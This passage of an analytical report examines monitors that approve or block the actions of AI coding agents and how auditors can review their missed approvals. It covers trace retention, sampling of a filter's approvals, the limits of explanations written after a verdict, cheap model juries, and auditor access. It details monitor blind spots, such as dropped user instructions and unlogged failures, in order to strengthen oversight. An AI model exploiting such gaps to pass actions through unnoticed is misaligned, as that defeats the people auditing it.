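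The model behind the monitor has also changed, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch to Sonnet 5 as the current default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The launch figures may describe an earlier design, and the share of misses with written reasoning could be quite different today. The monitor might still reason in text before it gives a score, and Anthropic could then hold traces that users never see. Anthropic's November 2026 changelog also describes a version of the check that runs on the company's servers, where a user would have no direct access to a trace.

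Who pays for the monitor's tokens may affect how much it writes. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on four of its plans for these tokens. Those users now have one less reason to turn the monitor off, but Anthropic bears the cost of any extra reasoning on those plans.

The bigger gap for an auditor looking for misses, meaning actions the monitor wrongly approved, is that Claude Code's "Recently denied" tab lists only blocked actions. The tab shows a shell command by the agent's description of it, so an auditor has to open the session to see the command itself. An organisation can also install a hook, a small program that runs at a set point, to capture the exact input of these denials. Anthropic notes that when the monitor fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action without adding it to the tab.

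OpenAI's Codex keeps more records on the user's machine. Its reviewer returns a rationale with its decision, and OpenAI says Codex stores transcripts of the reviews locally by default. Those transcripts should cover approvals as well as denials, so an auditor could search them for actions the reviewer wrongly approved.

### The human check that monitors replace

Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, but few people seem to do that. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve. People may look harder at a request that comes up rarely and covers a whole task.

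Most of those 97% were probably right, since most actions are harmless, so Anthropic also ran a test using dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

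Testers rejected only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers didn't have their own code at stake and didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring, so developers on a real project may be more careful. The comparison also comes from the company that sells the product. Still, the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily.

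An auditor's job differs from that of a developer trying to get work done, so the 13.6% doesn't carry over to auditing. The decline within a session might carry over, though, which is a reason to give auditors small batches of records and occasionally insert known errors to check that they are still paying attention.

### How other developers divide the work

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which reasons about whether content breaks a written policy. On subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant material, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. Even so, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computation in some launches.

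In some cases, OpenAI runs this reasoning in the background, so the user doesn't wait for it and OpenAI can still step in afterwards. An auditor gets the same trace whether or not the user waits. Running it in the background suits content that OpenAI can take down later, but would suit the branch deletion poorly because the damage is immediate.

OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can be more accurate than its reasoning models, but such a classifier gives a label without reasons. OpenAI recommends reasoning where policies change quickly or where an explainable label matters more than speed. Anyone who runs gpt-oss-safeguard, the open version of these models, can read its full reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's research blog, another of its methods, LASER, combines reasoning models with statistical classifiers that use very little compute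 to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

In Codex, the sandbox does the job of the filter. In the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions (7.2%) reached the reviewer, close to the 8.5% of harmless actions that Anthropic's filter flagged. The skipped actions are easier to audit in Codex because an auditor can look up the rule that let an action run inside the sandbox, but can't look up why a model did not flag one. At its low reasoning setting, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which is not comparable with Anthropic's rate on real ones.

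Cutting the reasoning doesn't always save time. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the monitor in the code editor Cursor. They found that models with less reasoning were sometimes slower, because a model that had trouble applying the policy could use more tokens and give a worse answer. They settled on a small model with enough reasoning to reach a clear decision. It can open files before deciding, which helps when a command only names the script that contains the dangerous code. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and gives the agent an explanation each time.

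A developer can use a two-stage design and still keep the explanation. Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, has the same kind of second stage, and its documentation, *Auto Mode*, specifies that the user can see a reason whenever that stage blocks an action.

### Longer records from cheaper models

Token counts are a poor guide to cost when models differ in price. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding faulty steps in 200 solutions to advanced maths problems. One used a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6, and the other used a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Output cost $25 per million tokens for Opus and $0.62 for gpt-oss-120b.

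Each juror first lists errors independently. The second step is either consolidation, which is cheaper, or deliberation. In consolidation, a model checks and merges the lists. In deliberation, the jurors take turns debating their findings under a moderator that isn't shown the problem or the solution. The score below combines the share of faulty steps that a judge finds with the share of correct steps that it doesn't flag.

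| Judge | Total tokens | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single pass | 4.2 million | $79.13 | 73.7 |
| Jury, consolidation | 14.3 million | $6.50 | 80.3 |
| Jury, deliberation | 31.9 million | $12.35 | 82.3 |

The jury with deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus but cost about a sixth as much. A developer who shortens an expensive judge's reasoning to save money may therefore do better to use a jury of cheaper models. OpenAI's monitorability tax is a similar trade, in which a smaller model produces longer traces. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 alone, so the jury did not beat every individual judge. The jury also takes longer, which matters little when grading solutions but a great deal when an agent has to wait for the monitor.

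The deliberating jury wrote about 80,000 tokens per solution, which would take more than four hours to read, so an auditor is unlikely to read the whole debate. The useful record is the final list, where each finding names a numbered step, describes the error and rates its severity. Jurors also quote the solution as evidence. In one case, a juror quotes step 3's claim that all but one of an equation's roots have absolute value below 1 and gives −2 as a counterexample, which a reader can check in a minute.

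The researchers scored only whether the jury flagged the right steps, so they don't know how often its descriptions are accurate. They did find the descriptions useful. When a model retried 877 flagged solutions to competition problems, it got 76.2% right with the descriptions and severity ratings, and 71.2% when it knew only which steps the jury had flagged.

### Sampling the unexplained verdicts

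A developer who keeps a one-token filter can still give auditors some information about the actions the filter lets through. The table compares four options, using Anthropic's launch rates and 300 tokens per reasoned check.

| Option | Output for 10,000 harmless actions | Misses per 100 dangerous actions | Misses with original reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about everything | 3,000,000 tokens | 10–17 | All |
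| Reason about flagged actions | 265,000 tokens | 17 | About 10 |
| Flagged actions and a random 5% of the rest | 402,000 tokens | About 17 | About 10 |
| Flagged actions, with later reasoning on request | 265,000 tokens, plus 300 per request | 17 | About 10 |

The range in the first row follows from the two-stage results. A monitor that reasoned about every action would presumably still release the ten dangerous actions it releases now. It might catch some, all or none of the seven the filter lets through. It could also block some harmless actions that the filter now approves.

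The random sample lets the developer estimate how many actions the filter misses, though it hardly changes how many of those misses have a trace. If the second stage reasons about 5% of the filter's approvals and would have blocked some of them, the developer can multiply that number by 20 to estimate the total. Without the sample, an auditor couldn't make this estimate, because the filter's misses would have no traces.

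A small sample can rule out only a high miss rate. If an auditor checks all 458 sampled approvals, recognises every miss and finds none, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 150 of the filter's approvals is a miss. That still allows about 60 misses among 9,150 approvals. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean cases, which would contain 9 million tokens of reasoning.

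Recording the filter's probability for each answer would make a sample more efficient. A log of single words doesn't distinguish a "no" with a probability of 55% from one with 99.9%, although the model has already computed those probabilities. With them, the developer could select more of the close calls for reasoning and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample should still include some confident approvals, since the filter can be wrong even when it assigns a high probability to its answer.

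### Why a later explanation is not the original reason

The last option looks the cheapest, because the developer pays for reasoning only when someone disputes a verdict. But if a filter answered "no" without writing anything, no reasoning text contributed to that verdict, and an explanation that a model writes later is a new analysis of the same case. Asking for the explanation also changes the instruction, from a quick answer that leans towards blocking to a considered one.

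Even an identical request may produce a different result. Gomes and McPeak ran cases repeatedly and looked for ones with split verdicts, such as six allows and four blocks. If the original verdict on such a case was "allow", a rerun has a 40% chance of producing an argument for blocking, which would not explain the approval. A rerun that reaches the original verdict may still do so for a different reason. Telling the model which verdict to explain removes the disagreement, but the model may then invent a justification.

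The model may also have changed. If an auditor questioned a verdict from April 2026 and reran the case on the current default, the new explanation would come from Sonnet 5, although the verdict came from Sonnet 4.6.

When an auditor reruns a monitor's decision, the input is the easiest part to get wrong. A user can tell Claude Code not to push any changes until they have reviewed them, and the monitor finds that instruction by rereading the session before each verdict. Claude Code condenses long sessions, however, and Anthropic warns that the instruction may be lost. If the monitor then allows a push, an auditor who gives the full session to the same model will probably get a clear explanation of why the push should be blocked. The auditor might conclude that the monitor failed to apply the instruction, when the instruction was missing from its input.

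Reasoning written after the verdict is still useful as a second opinion on whether the verdict was right. To make it as informative as possible, a developer should save exactly what the monitor read, the prompt, the model version, its settings and the probability of the verdict. An auditor can then reproduce the decision and run deletion tests on it, which give better evidence of the cause than an explanation written afterwards. LatentGRM's vectors would at least date from the original decision, though a person can't read them directly.

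Storage is rarely a reason to discard a trace, because ten thousand traces of 300 tokens take up about 12 megabytes. The harder problem is that traces and sessions may contain private code or passwords, so the developer has to limit who can open them.

### Who gets to see the records

Outsiders usually see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. Companies commonly show users only a summary of the reasoning trace, which can leave out a sentence an auditor needs. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish internal reasoning, because public scrutiny could push them to make the reasoning look presentable at the expense of its honesty. This is a good argument against publication, but a weaker one against letting an auditor read evaluators' traces in confidence, as long as the developer doesn't then train the evaluator to produce traces that please the auditor.

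Access to individual cases can change an assessment. In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing examples that were not public, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

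Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system, and they must stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

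A judge that ranks job applicants falls in the high-risk class, but a monitor for a coding agent probably doesn't. Neither article explicitly requires a reasoning trace. A log of the time, the application and the score may be enough for Article 12, but an overseer who wanted to know why an applicant scored badly would have to assess the application again.
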